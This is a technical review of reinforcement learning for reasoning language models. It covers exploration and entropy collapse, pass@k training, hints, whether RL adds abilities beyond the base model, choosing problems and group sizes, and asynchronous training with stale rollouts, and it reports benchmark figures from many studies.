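Exploration methods aim to produce successes that a model would otherwise almost never sample, whereas better update rules and denser feedback help it learn more from the successes it already has. If exploration methods work, they can raise the best performance RL can reach, as well as speed up learning, which would extend scaling by more than any constant efficiency gain. Experiments show that ordinary RL narrows the range of solutions a model tries, and that fairly simple changes reduce this effect. There is less evidence that RL can teach a model to solve problems well beyond what its base model can solve, and most of that evidence comes from tasks that pre-training hardly covered.

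### Problems the model never solves

A model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, since all the advantages are zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are also the problems that most need new ways of reasoning.

A model with a pass rate of p on a problem needs 1/p attempts on average to reach its first success, which is 100 attempts at a pass rate of 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. With eight attempts per group, about one group in 13 contains a success at 1%, and one in 1,250 at 0.01%. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the first success at a pass rate of 0.01% takes 100 million tokens on average, and there is a 37% chance that the first 10,000 attempts all fail.

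### Entropy collapse

RL can also make rare solutions rarer. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 20% of its attempts and by another in 2%. Training reinforces the first method ten times as often, so the gap between them grows. Over many problems, this concentrates probability on a few familiar solutions until the model's attempts are nearly identical and its score stops improving.

Policy entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero if one token is certain, and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if two are equally likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in RL runs that took no measures to preserve it. They fitted the relation between entropy H and the score R with

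R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants. The score rises as entropy falls, but entropy cannot fall below zero, so the formula implies a limit of R = b − a. If H falls from 0.6 to 0.06, for example, exp(H) falls from 1.82 to 1.06, and the model has already made 92% of the gain it can ever make. More compute would add almost nothing.

The formula describes runs without countermeasures, and it doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the highest possible entropy falls as the expected reward rises, once the model does better than choosing uniformly among its possible responses. Some loss of entropy is therefore a normal part of learning the right answers. But entropy can also rise while a model improves. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared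 Nvidia's ProRL, a model trained with several measures against entropy collapse, with its starting model. Average accuracy on maths had risen from 54.5% to 65.4% and entropy per token from 0.44 to 0.52, although the final answers had become less varied.

### Keeping attempts varied

The simplest remedy is DAPO's looser upper clipping limit, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster. Cui and colleagues compared it with two methods of their own that target the updates which reduce entropy most, those to tokens that combine a high probability with a high advantage. Clip-Cov excludes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to them. The software documentation in verl's *Recipe* (2025) gives the average scores on seven maths benchmarks:

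| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Looser upper clipping | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Once entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. The version of KL-Cov tested in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) penalises only 0.02% of tokens. The larger model gained most on AIME 2024 and 2025, about 15 points on each, or four to five of the 30 problems. Looser clipping gave nearly the same gain on AIME 2024 but lowered the larger model's score on MATH-500, an easier test, from 84% to 77%.

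An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its token probabilities spread out. It is hard to tune, because it rewards useless variety as much as useful variety. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried three strengths in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. Training collapsed with the strongest, and performance eventually declined with the weaker two. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead add an entropy term to the advantage in *Reasoning with Exploration*. But *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that entropy-based advantages can speed up entropy collapse once entropy has begun to fall.

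Another approach is to restrict which tokens the model learns from. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, where its reasoning could go several ways. The model performed as well on six benchmarks as when trained on all tokens, and sometimes better. Training on only the other 80% reduced entropy considerably. The method saves little compute per step, since the model must still generate and process every token.

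### Training for pass@k

Ordinary RL judges each attempt on its own, which favours a safe approach over a risky one that occasionally works. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and a model can raise it by trying k different approaches. Chen, Qin and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, trained models for this directly. Their method treats every possible set of k attempts as a unit and rewards the set if it contains a success. An attempt's advantage is the average over all the sets it belongs to. With n attempts, w of them wrong, the average reward of a set is

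1 − C(w, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The researchers derived the advantages from this exactly, so the method needs no extra rollouts.

In a group of eight attempts with k = 4, a single correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.00. If four are correct, each gets only +0.12, and if five or more are correct, every advantage is zero, because any four attempts must then include a success. GRPO would give each correct attempt +2.65 when one is correct and +1.00 when four are. Pass@k training therefore gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves, and stops training on a problem once the model solves it about half the time.

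This training alone does not make a model reliable, so the researchers followed it with ordinary RL. On a set of logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 4.7% before training, 12.9% after ordinary RL and 30.8% after the two stages. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 10.9%, 45.2% and 46.8%. The puzzles about codes and ciphers help explain why adding the first stage helped the smaller model so much more. The smaller model solved 1.2% of them after ordinary RL and 96.9% after the two stages, while the larger model reached 95.8% with ordinary RL alone. Chen, Qin and colleagues' method seems to help most when a model would not find the solution through ordinary RL, and to add little otherwise.

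### Hints and partial solutions

None of these methods helps much if the model's chance of success is practically zero. In that case, developers can start the model partway through a known solution. If being given the first steps raises its pass rate from 0.01% to 10%, the expected number of attempts to get one success falls from 10,000 to ten. The model still has to learn to solve the problem without help, so the real reduction is smaller.

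*POPE* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution and lets it generate the rest. It reports that mixing in easy problems does not solve the difficulty of exploration, because the model gets worse at learning the hard problems as it starts to solve the easy ones. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes the beginnings from earlier rollouts, which reuses the compute that went into finding those solutions. In its examples, the pass rate stays near zero until the given part includes a key step, such as a lemma the proof depends on, and then jumps. The method also trains on the original problems, and the improvement carried over to them. Fine-tuning on the earlier solutions before RL raised single-attempt accuracy but soon reduced the variety of attempts.

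Hints can help without containing part of the answer. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, suggested different strategies for each problem. Training with these hints gave an average score of 43.8%, compared with 41.5% for training with partial solutions, even with the best length of partial solution chosen for each benchmark. GPT-4o mini failed all 16 of its own attempts on about a third of the 200 problems checked, so the hints seem to work by widening the search. This is useful for developers at the frontier, who may have no stronger model or human solution to copy.

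### The case that RL adds no new abilities

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, exploration has a fixed limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 in some tests. They compared base models with RL-trained versions in maths, coding and visual reasoning, using Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model.

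The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

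An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average accuracy rises from 25.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

A model given hundreds of attempts might guess a maths answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. The same crossover appeared on coding problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Sampling more randomly from the RL-trained model recovered only part of the loss, so low entropy was not the whole cause. However, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, using new solutions that came from the teacher.

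*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a short RL run. A small Qwen model got 29 school maths problems wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each.

### Prolonged training

Nvidia replied that the RL runs were too short and their tasks too familiar. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles, using looser upper clipping, problem filtering and a KL penalty. Its developers periodically reset the penalty's reference model so that the policy could keep changing. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second version ran for 3,000 steps, compared with 832 for the longest run that Yue and colleagues describe for their coding models. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*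 (2026), ProRL's developers found lasting gains at high k on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, but plateaus on others.

Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, tested the second version on 3,404 questions with up to 16,384 attempts each. It solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved (6% of that model's failures), but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved (7% of its successes). Only 9 of the 48 gains were in maths. Every other RL-trained model they compared in this way also lost more questions than it gained.

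These counts understate what RL achieved. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's model was right on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the starting model, yet the counts treat them as equal because both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. A user would certainly notice that improvement, but would hardly notice the loss of a solution that appeared once in 8,000 attempts. Rare solutions matter more for later training, because RL can only reinforce solutions that the model samples.

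### Follow-ups in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even as its pass@256 falls. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 is already close to 100%, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. It can only make the model's attempts less varied, and the model may then lose rare solutions to other problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths for 20 passes through the data. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance explains some of these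 changes, because a model with a pass rate of 0.1% on a problem fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's. The model could learn from these problems because they scored failures as −1 and subtracted no group average, so the update made the wrong attempts less likely and left more probability for everything else. A refined version of the method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it reached 63.3%, against 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO, though the ten-point gain over the base model is only three problems. The method was less reliable on single attempts, with an accuracy of 37.1% on OlympiadBench, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

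Controlled experiments help explain why earlier studies disagreed. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pre-training had covered the task thinly and the RL problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, reached a compatible conclusion with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They made some digits rare in pre-training, then used GRPO to train the network on those digits. Pass@k rose at first, but later fell as the network forgot the common digits. On this account, new abilities are easiest to see in unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little to forget. In maths and coding, which pre-training covers heavily, forgetting can outweigh the gains.

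Researchers who study models' internals still disagree about what RL changes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in RL and present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes a model's final outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The studies measured different things, so both could be right.

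### How much room is left

Even if RL could never go beyond the base model, it would still have much room to improve. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, by how far each trained model's single-attempt accuracy fell short of the base model's pass@256. The gaps were all similar, ranging from 42.6 to 43.9 points. Lucky guesses account for some of each gap, since a model can guess some maths answers in 256 attempts, but all six algorithms left most of the base model's potential unused.

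How much closing this gap helps depends on whether the method raises the ceiling. In the earlier example, where the model was close to a ceiling of 60%, doubling efficiency added only 1.3 points. Raising the ceiling to 65% would add 4.7 points and take the score to 62.9%, which the old method could not reach with any amount of compute.

Liu, Lu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the ceiling can be raised. They continued training from ProRL after it had levelled off, using 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. With 16 attempts, the maths score started at 61.7%, peaked slightly above 62.0%, and ended at 62.0% after 134 hours on 64 H100 chips. With 512, it reached 62.6% in 98 hours and 63.0% in 174, and was still rising. Part of the speedup came from using the hardware more efficiently, because larger batches nearly doubled the number of rollouts generated per second. The larger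 number of attempts did raise the ceiling, but so far only by about one point after some 11,000 chip-hours.

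## Experiments on choosing problems and attempts

ProRL's developers got past a plateau by raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512, but many training runs waste a good part of their attempts. Developers can reduce this waste by choosing which problems the model attempts, how many times it attempts each one, and which attempts it learns from. Several methods roughly halve training time, but often compared with a baseline that discards much of the text it generates. In the most careful comparison with plain GRPO, choosing problems well saved about a fifth of the tokens on two of six small models and had no significant benefit on the other four.

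### Which problems produce a gradient

A group whose attempts all succeed or all fail adds nothing to the update, because every reward equals the group's average. How often this happens depends on the pass rate p. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average of R² is p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5. The chance that all n attempts get the same result is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ:

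| Pass rate | Reward variance | Wasted groups of 8 | Wasted groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | almost none |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 66% | 4% |

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that every group with mixed results then has the same sum of squared advantages, so the expected sum depends only on how often results are mixed. In groups of eight, a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 gives about three times as much signal by this measure as one with a pass rate of 0.05. Without the division, it would give more than five times as much.

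### Filtering after generation

The simplest remedy is to drop groups whose results are all the same (zero-variance groups) before the update. This saves training computation but no generation. By the usual approximation, training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it, so dropping half of the groups cuts total computation by a factor of 1.6. The saving in time is smaller. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation took at least half of the total training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If it takes exactly half, dropping half of the groups shortens training by a quarter.

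Filtering also shrinks the batch, which makes the gradient noisier. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes two runs that generated 1,152 attempts per step in groups of four. At the last logged step, one run kept 432 of them and the other kept 240.

DAPO's dynamic sampling keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. It accounted for 8 points of DAPO's gain on AIME, but it can require far more generation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) found that it could generate 3 to 9 times more samples per batch, and saved some of the surplus usable attempts for the next batch. Learning curves often hide this extra generation because, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes, researchers count training steps rather than sampling rounds, which can be five times as many.

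*DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling hardly changed total training time. In its system, every chip waits for the longest attempts to finish, so the extra attempts can run on chips that would otherwise be idle. But they still use computation, and a system without idle chips would have no spare capacity for them. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, counted the discarded attempts in the budget. Dynamic sampling then scored 1.8 points lower than plain GRPO on small Qwen3 models.

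### Skipping problems before generation

To avoid generating useless attempts, the training program has to predict which problems will produce them. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRESO, a method that makes this prediction from each problem's past results. Over 90% of the problems with uniform results in one pass through the data also had uniform results in an earlier pass. GRESO therefore becomes more likely to skip a problem each time its results are uniform again, but always leaves some chance of trying it.

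*Act Only When It Pays* compares GRESO with dynamic sampling on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRESO cut the number of rollouts from 13.1 million to 6.3 million, generation time from 156 hours to 66, and total training time from 178 hours to 88. Roughly halving the training time is equivalent to six months of compute growth at 4x a year. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 57.5% compared with 57.8%. The experiment does not show how much GRESO saves over plain GRPO.

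The same problem affects the best-known result in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is that its method, MoPPS, matched dynamic sampling with 21% of the rollouts. MoPPS keeps a running estimate of each problem's pass rate, with a measure of uncertainty, and favours problems that the model is likely to solve about half the time. If dynamic sampling generates five times as many rollouts as plain GRPO, 21% of that is about what plain GRPO generates. The comparison with choosing problems at random is more useful, and MoPPS was 1.8 times as fast as that on Countdown, a number puzzle.

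Until the model has attempted a problem, there are no past results from which to estimate its difficulty. ThinkPrior starts with estimates based on another model's answers. Early in training, this more than halved the number of groups whose attempts all got the same result. Adding ThinkPrior to DAPO cut the rollouts needed for the same number of updates by 10.6%, with the same accuracy. For agents, *Selective Rollout* (2026) compares the attempts in a group partway through and stops them if they are too similar, since they will probably all get the same result.

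Singh and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of problem selection. They fixed their hypotheses in advance, repeated each comparison with many random seeds, and gave every method the same budget of generated tokens. At each step, a simple predictor estimated the pass rates of 24 candidate problems from the model's internal state. The model then trained on the six with estimated pass rates closest to 50% and two random ones.

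Selection raised accuracy by 1.7 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 0.8 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Both reached plain GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens and 85% to 87% of the training time, which is worth a little over a month of compute growth. Even this advantage was temporary. When the researchers doubled the training budget for the smaller model, the lead shrank from 1.9 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5. Plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate also came within half a point of the selection method. (By the same accounting, none of four forms of step-level credit, including one modelled on VinePPO, beat plain GRPO when given as much training time.)

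Their results also cast doubt on the usual explanation for why selection works. Selection increased the share of groups with mixed results by 8 to 19 points in every setting with the standard learning rate, but improved accuracy in only some of them. It helped mostly when the candidates' average predicted pass rate was below 50%, so that choosing problems near 50% moved training towards easier ones. This rule correctly predicted the results of five of six further tests. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and wrote at most 768 tokens per answer, so the gain could differ for long reasoning.

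### Retiring problems and adjusting difficulty

Developers can also remove problems permanently once the model has mastered them. *ReNCE* (2026) retires problems with a pass rate above 80% and trains only on groups in which at least half of the attempts failed. It found this second rule significantly better than filtering out only the groups whose attempts all passed or all failed. Retiring a problem saves all later generation on it, but the paper's threshold is strict, because at a pass rate of 80%, five out of six groups of eight attempts still have mixed results.

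Difficulty schedules try to keep the model near a 50% pass rate throughout training. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, gave each maths problem a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on how often a 7-billion-parameter model failed it. Their method, AdaRFT, trains on the problems closest to a target difficulty T, then adjusts the target:

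new T = T + 50 · tanh(2 · (average reward − 0.5))

They also keep T within the range of the scores. If the model solves 80% of a batch, T rises by 27 points, and if it solves half, T stays the same. In tests with targets of 20%, 50% and 80%, the 50% target worked best.

Across two Qwen models and three mixes of easy and hard problems, plain PPO needed 27% to 72% more steps to match AdaRFT partway through training. AdaRFT's early steps also tended to take less time, because easier problems have shorter solutions. With this saving included, AdaRFT was 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as plain PPO. A one-off filter that removed problems with pass rates of at most 10% or at least 90% was slower than plain PPO in five of the six settings, perhaps because it also removed problems that would have become useful later.

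These figures come from single runs and exclude the computation used to measure difficulty. Shi and colleagues sampled 128 attempts at each problem, or 1.28 million for a set of 10,000. A training run of 100 steps with 1,024 problems per step needs only about 100,000 attempts if the model tries each problem once. The difficulty scores therefore save computation overall only if developers reuse them in many runs or obtain them with less computation. Training with difficulty ratings from GPT-4o also outperformed plain PPO, though by a smaller margin.

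### Learning from only some attempts

The model can also generate many attempts at a problem and train on only a few. Xu, Savani and colleagues (*Not All Rollouts are Useful*, 2025) choose the subset whose rewards vary most. With rewards of 0 and 1, this means half successes and half failures, if there are enough of each. In six experiments on models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, their method, PODS, reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast as GRPO did.

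PODS doesn't reduce the number of attempts generated, and sometimes it increases it. In one experiment, PODS generated 64 attempts and trained on 16, while the baseline generated 16 and trained on all of them. By the usual approximation, each PODS step took 1.75 times as many operations as a baseline step. PODS was still faster because chips generate text much more efficiently in large batches, whereas training on large batches runs out of memory. The gain therefore depends on the hardware and may be smaller for developers who already keep their chips busy.

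### How many attempts per problem

A fixed budget of C rollouts can go to more attempts per problem (n), more problems per batch (B) or more updates (M), since C = n × B × M. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 H200 chip-hours to find the best way to divide this budget. They ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and checked the main result on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

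The researchers built two sets of maths problems based on the starting model's pass rate. The 6,000 easy problems had pass rates of 30% to 60%, and the model solved each of the 5,000 hard ones at most once in 16 attempts. The researchers tried 8 to 2,048 attempts per problem and 32 to 1,024 problems per batch, up to a limit on the total batch size. For each number of attempts per problem, they fitted a saturating curve to the validation score as compute grew, then found which curve was highest at each compute budget.

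The best group size, n, rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Small groups improved the model quickly at first because they allowed more updates, but the gains flattened early. On the easy set, the best n eventually reached 512, and larger groups did no better. The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured compute in tokens and when they replaced GRPO with PPO or CISPO.

On the hard set, the best n levelled off sooner, and 512 attempts gave a lower final score than smaller groups, even though rare successes take many attempts to find. Cheng and colleagues explain that very large groups spend most of their extra attempts on problems the model still cannot solve, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems where it has begun to succeed. Larger groups mainly made the model more reliable on easy problems, so that all four test attempts succeeded more often, while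 on hard problems they mainly increased the number solved at least once in four attempts.

The best number of attempts per problem also depends on the size of the problem set. With 6,000 easy problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With only 500, it stopped improving at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. On the easy set, changing the number of attempts per problem moved the score by up to 9.2%, while changing the number of problems per batch moved it by up to 1.9%. On the hard set the two effects were similar, at 3.1% and 2.2%.

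At equal compute, groups of 8 attempts left some initially easy problems almost unsolved, while groups of 128 improved the set more evenly. In a simple theory that treats each problem separately, more updates should be better than more attempts per update. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between this theory and the results to interference, in which learning one problem makes the model worse at another.

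The playbook does not give a single compute-equivalent gain, because the benefit of a larger group depends on the budget. A developer who chooses n in small experiments will probably choose too few attempts for a large run and reach a plateau too early. The experiments did not filter out zero-variance groups. Filtering would remove some of the waste that makes large groups inefficient on hard problems, so the best n might differ in a run that uses it.

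### Hard problems and the supply of new ones

A filter can discard the problems that a model most needs to learn. At a pass rate of 1%, dynamic sampling rejects 92% of groups of eight attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this narrows training to problems of medium difficulty, and gives harder problems more attempts instead. The compute required rises quickly as the pass rate falls. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives a formula for the average number of attempts needed to get both a success and a failure on a problem with pass rate p: 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. This is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. Hints are likely to work better for problems that the model never solves.

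A problem's usefulness also changes during training. In the GRESO experiments, about 20% of the problems that had once given uniform results later gave mixed ones, so a permanent filter would have excluded them. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed 128 times, it lost the ability to solve many easier ones. Making half of the training set easy problems largely prevented this, with only a small loss on the hard ones.

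If 30% of rollouts go to groups with uniform results, filtering out all of those groups multiplies the number of useful rollouts by at most 1.43, and developers can make that gain only once. As the model improves, more problems become too easy, leaving fewer useful ones. If 80% of DAPO's 17,000 problems gave uniform results, a model training on 512 problems per batch would go through the remaining 3,400 in about seven steps. *Prompt replay* (2026) reused medium-difficulty problems and found faster progress early on. With aggressive reuse, however, the model could plateau sooner, and the baseline eventually caught up.

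## Measurements of rollout cost: asynchronous training, data reuse and faster generation

Choosing problems well reduces the number of rollouts a model needs. Developers can also use less chip time per rollout, or train on each rollout more than once. The best-documented method is asynchronous training, in which some chips generate new rollouts while others update the model. It typically makes a run 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast, with little or no loss of accuracy. But most of that gain comes from keeping chips from sitting idle, so developers can get it only once, and several already have.

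### Where the time goes

At each step, a training system generates rollouts, scores them, updates the weights and copies the new weights to the generating program. In synchronous training, each of these operations starts only after the previous one finishes.

Generation is usually the longest part of a training step. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which it took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of step time, the last for tasks with long outputs. Their own measurements were 49% on a workload with shorter answers and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. *Jet-RL* (2026) reports that generation with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took over 70% of the time once rollouts could exceed 8,000 tokens.

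If generation takes 70% of a run's time, doubling its speed cuts the run to 0.70/2 + 0.30 = 0.65 of its original time, making the run 1.54 times as fast. Even instant generation would make it only 3.3 times as fast. If generation takes 49% of the time, doubling its speed makes the run 1.32 times as fast, and instant generation would make it just under twice as fast.

Generation takes a much smaller share of the arithmetic, usually approximated as 2 of the 8 operations per parameter for each token. If that quarter of the arithmetic takes 70% of the time, chips perform only about a seventh as many operations per hour during generation as during training. One reason is that a model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Many rollouts can share the same read, so large batches are far more efficient. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and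 colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model's output on one H100 chip rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts, up to 128.

The other reason is that chips have to wait for the longest rollouts. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, found that the longest 1% of rollouts were more than ten times the median length, both on public maths problems and in production. As shorter rollouts finish, each chip has fewer to process together, and eventually most chips sit idle until the last few rollouts end. *ReFlow* (2026) measured idle time of up to 60% of a training step.

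### How asynchronous training works

An asynchronous system keeps both kinds of work going at once:

1. The developer divides the chips into generators and trainers.
2. A generator starts a new rollout whenever one finishes, so its batch stays full. Finished rollouts go into a queue.
3. The trainers take a batch as soon as the queue holds enough rollouts, and update the model.
4. The generators pause briefly to load the new weights, then continue their unfinished rollouts. A single rollout can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model.
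5. A staleness limit prevents the trainers from using rollouts that are too old.

AReaL, a system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group that Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, describe, enforces the limit before generation. It starts a new rollout only if

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the total number of rollouts so far, including the new one, B is the batch size, i is the number of updates to the model so far, and η is the staleness limit. With batches of 512, ten completed updates and a limit of 4, the system can have started up to 7,680 rollouts. The trainers have used 5,120 of them, which leaves at most five batches in progress or waiting. If η is 0, only one batch can be outstanding, and training is synchronous again. Other systems let the generators run ahead and discard rollouts that have become too old, as *Li²SAO* (2026) does.

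Systems also differ in how they handle a weight change partway through a rollout. At that point, the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens (the KV cache) come from the old weights. AReaL recalculates them. PipelineRL saves that work by keeping them, which made its rollouts only slightly more off-policy. DORA avoids the problem by running several versions of the model at once, so each rollout finishes under the version that started it.

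Generation and training can share chips instead of using separate groups. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek alternates between the two and interrupts unfinished rollouts to start training once enough others are ready.

### Measured speed-ups

Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with verl, a widely used synchronous system, on Nvidia H800 chips:

| Model and task | Chips | verl | AReaL | Speed-up |
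|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, maths | 128 | 33.6 hours | 14.8 hours | 2.3x |
| 7B, maths | 192 | 52.1 hours | 25.4 hours | 2.1x |
| 14B, coding | 256 | 44.4 hours | 21.9 hours | 2.0x |
| 32B, coding | 384 | 46.4 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.5x |

Fu and colleagues estimated verl's training hours from its measured throughput. Their headline speed-up of 2.77x is for the smallest model and is measured against AReaL's own synchronous mode, which was slower than verl. Asynchronous training hardly reduced accuracy, with models scoring between 0.2 points lower and 1.4 points higher than those trained in the synchronous mode on the main benchmark for each task.

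PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as conventional RL when training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 128 H100 chips. It was faster because it generated rollouts more quickly; the model learned about as much from each rollout as in stable conventional runs. However, Piché and colleagues partly simulated the conventional system, using fewer chips and correcting for the difference. They expect a smaller advantage with few chips, because each chip then has enough rollouts to stay busy anyway.

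In the DORA experiments, the speed-up was much larger for generation than for the whole training step. On 64 H800 chips, the time spent only on generation fell from 14.9 minutes per step to 1.8, an 8.2-fold reduction, but the whole step became only 1.56 times as fast. It would have been 2.3 times as fast if the rest of the step had taken the same time as before. The reported shares imply that the rest grew from about 8 minutes to 13, probably because training could no longer use all the chips. On 128 chips, the whole step was 1.93 times as fast. In production, with a model of about 500 billion parameters and up to 4,096 accelerators, Hu and colleagues report an end-to-end speed-up of 2x to 4x with no loss of quality.

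*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that updating weights during generation gave up to four times the throughput on the same hardware without hurting accuracy. Such figures depend heavily on the baseline. In an example from Gholipour and colleagues' survey, StreamRL was 1.12 to 2.12 times as fast as verl but only 1.06 to 1.41 times as fast as a baseline that StreamRL's developers built.

### How old the data can be

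Importance ratios correct for the difference between the current model and the version that generated a rollout. The exact ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If a few rollouts end up with very large ratios, they dominate the update. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the ratio of rollout i. Eight rollouts with equal ratios have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a ratio of 10 and the others have ratios of 1, it falls to 2.7.

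Longer responses make this much worse. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1%. The effective sample size is then roughly exp(−0.0001 · T) times the actual sample size, where T is the number of tokens. This fraction is 90% for 1,000 tokens, 37% for 10,000 and practically zero for 100,000. Capping the ratios or correcting each token separately reduces the noise but makes the correction inexact.

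Fu and colleagues measured the cost of staleness by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with different limits. Standard PPO restricts how far the model can move from the version that generated the data, which is a poor reference point when that version is old. They modified PPO to measure movement from the model as it stood just before the current training step, with a separate ratio to correct for the data's age. The scores are for AIME 2024:

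| Staleness limit (training steps) | Tokens trained on per second | Score with standard PPO | Score with modified PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129,000 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 269,000 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 357,000 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 357,000 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 372,000 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 382,000 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| None | 397,000 | 34.0% | 36.9% |

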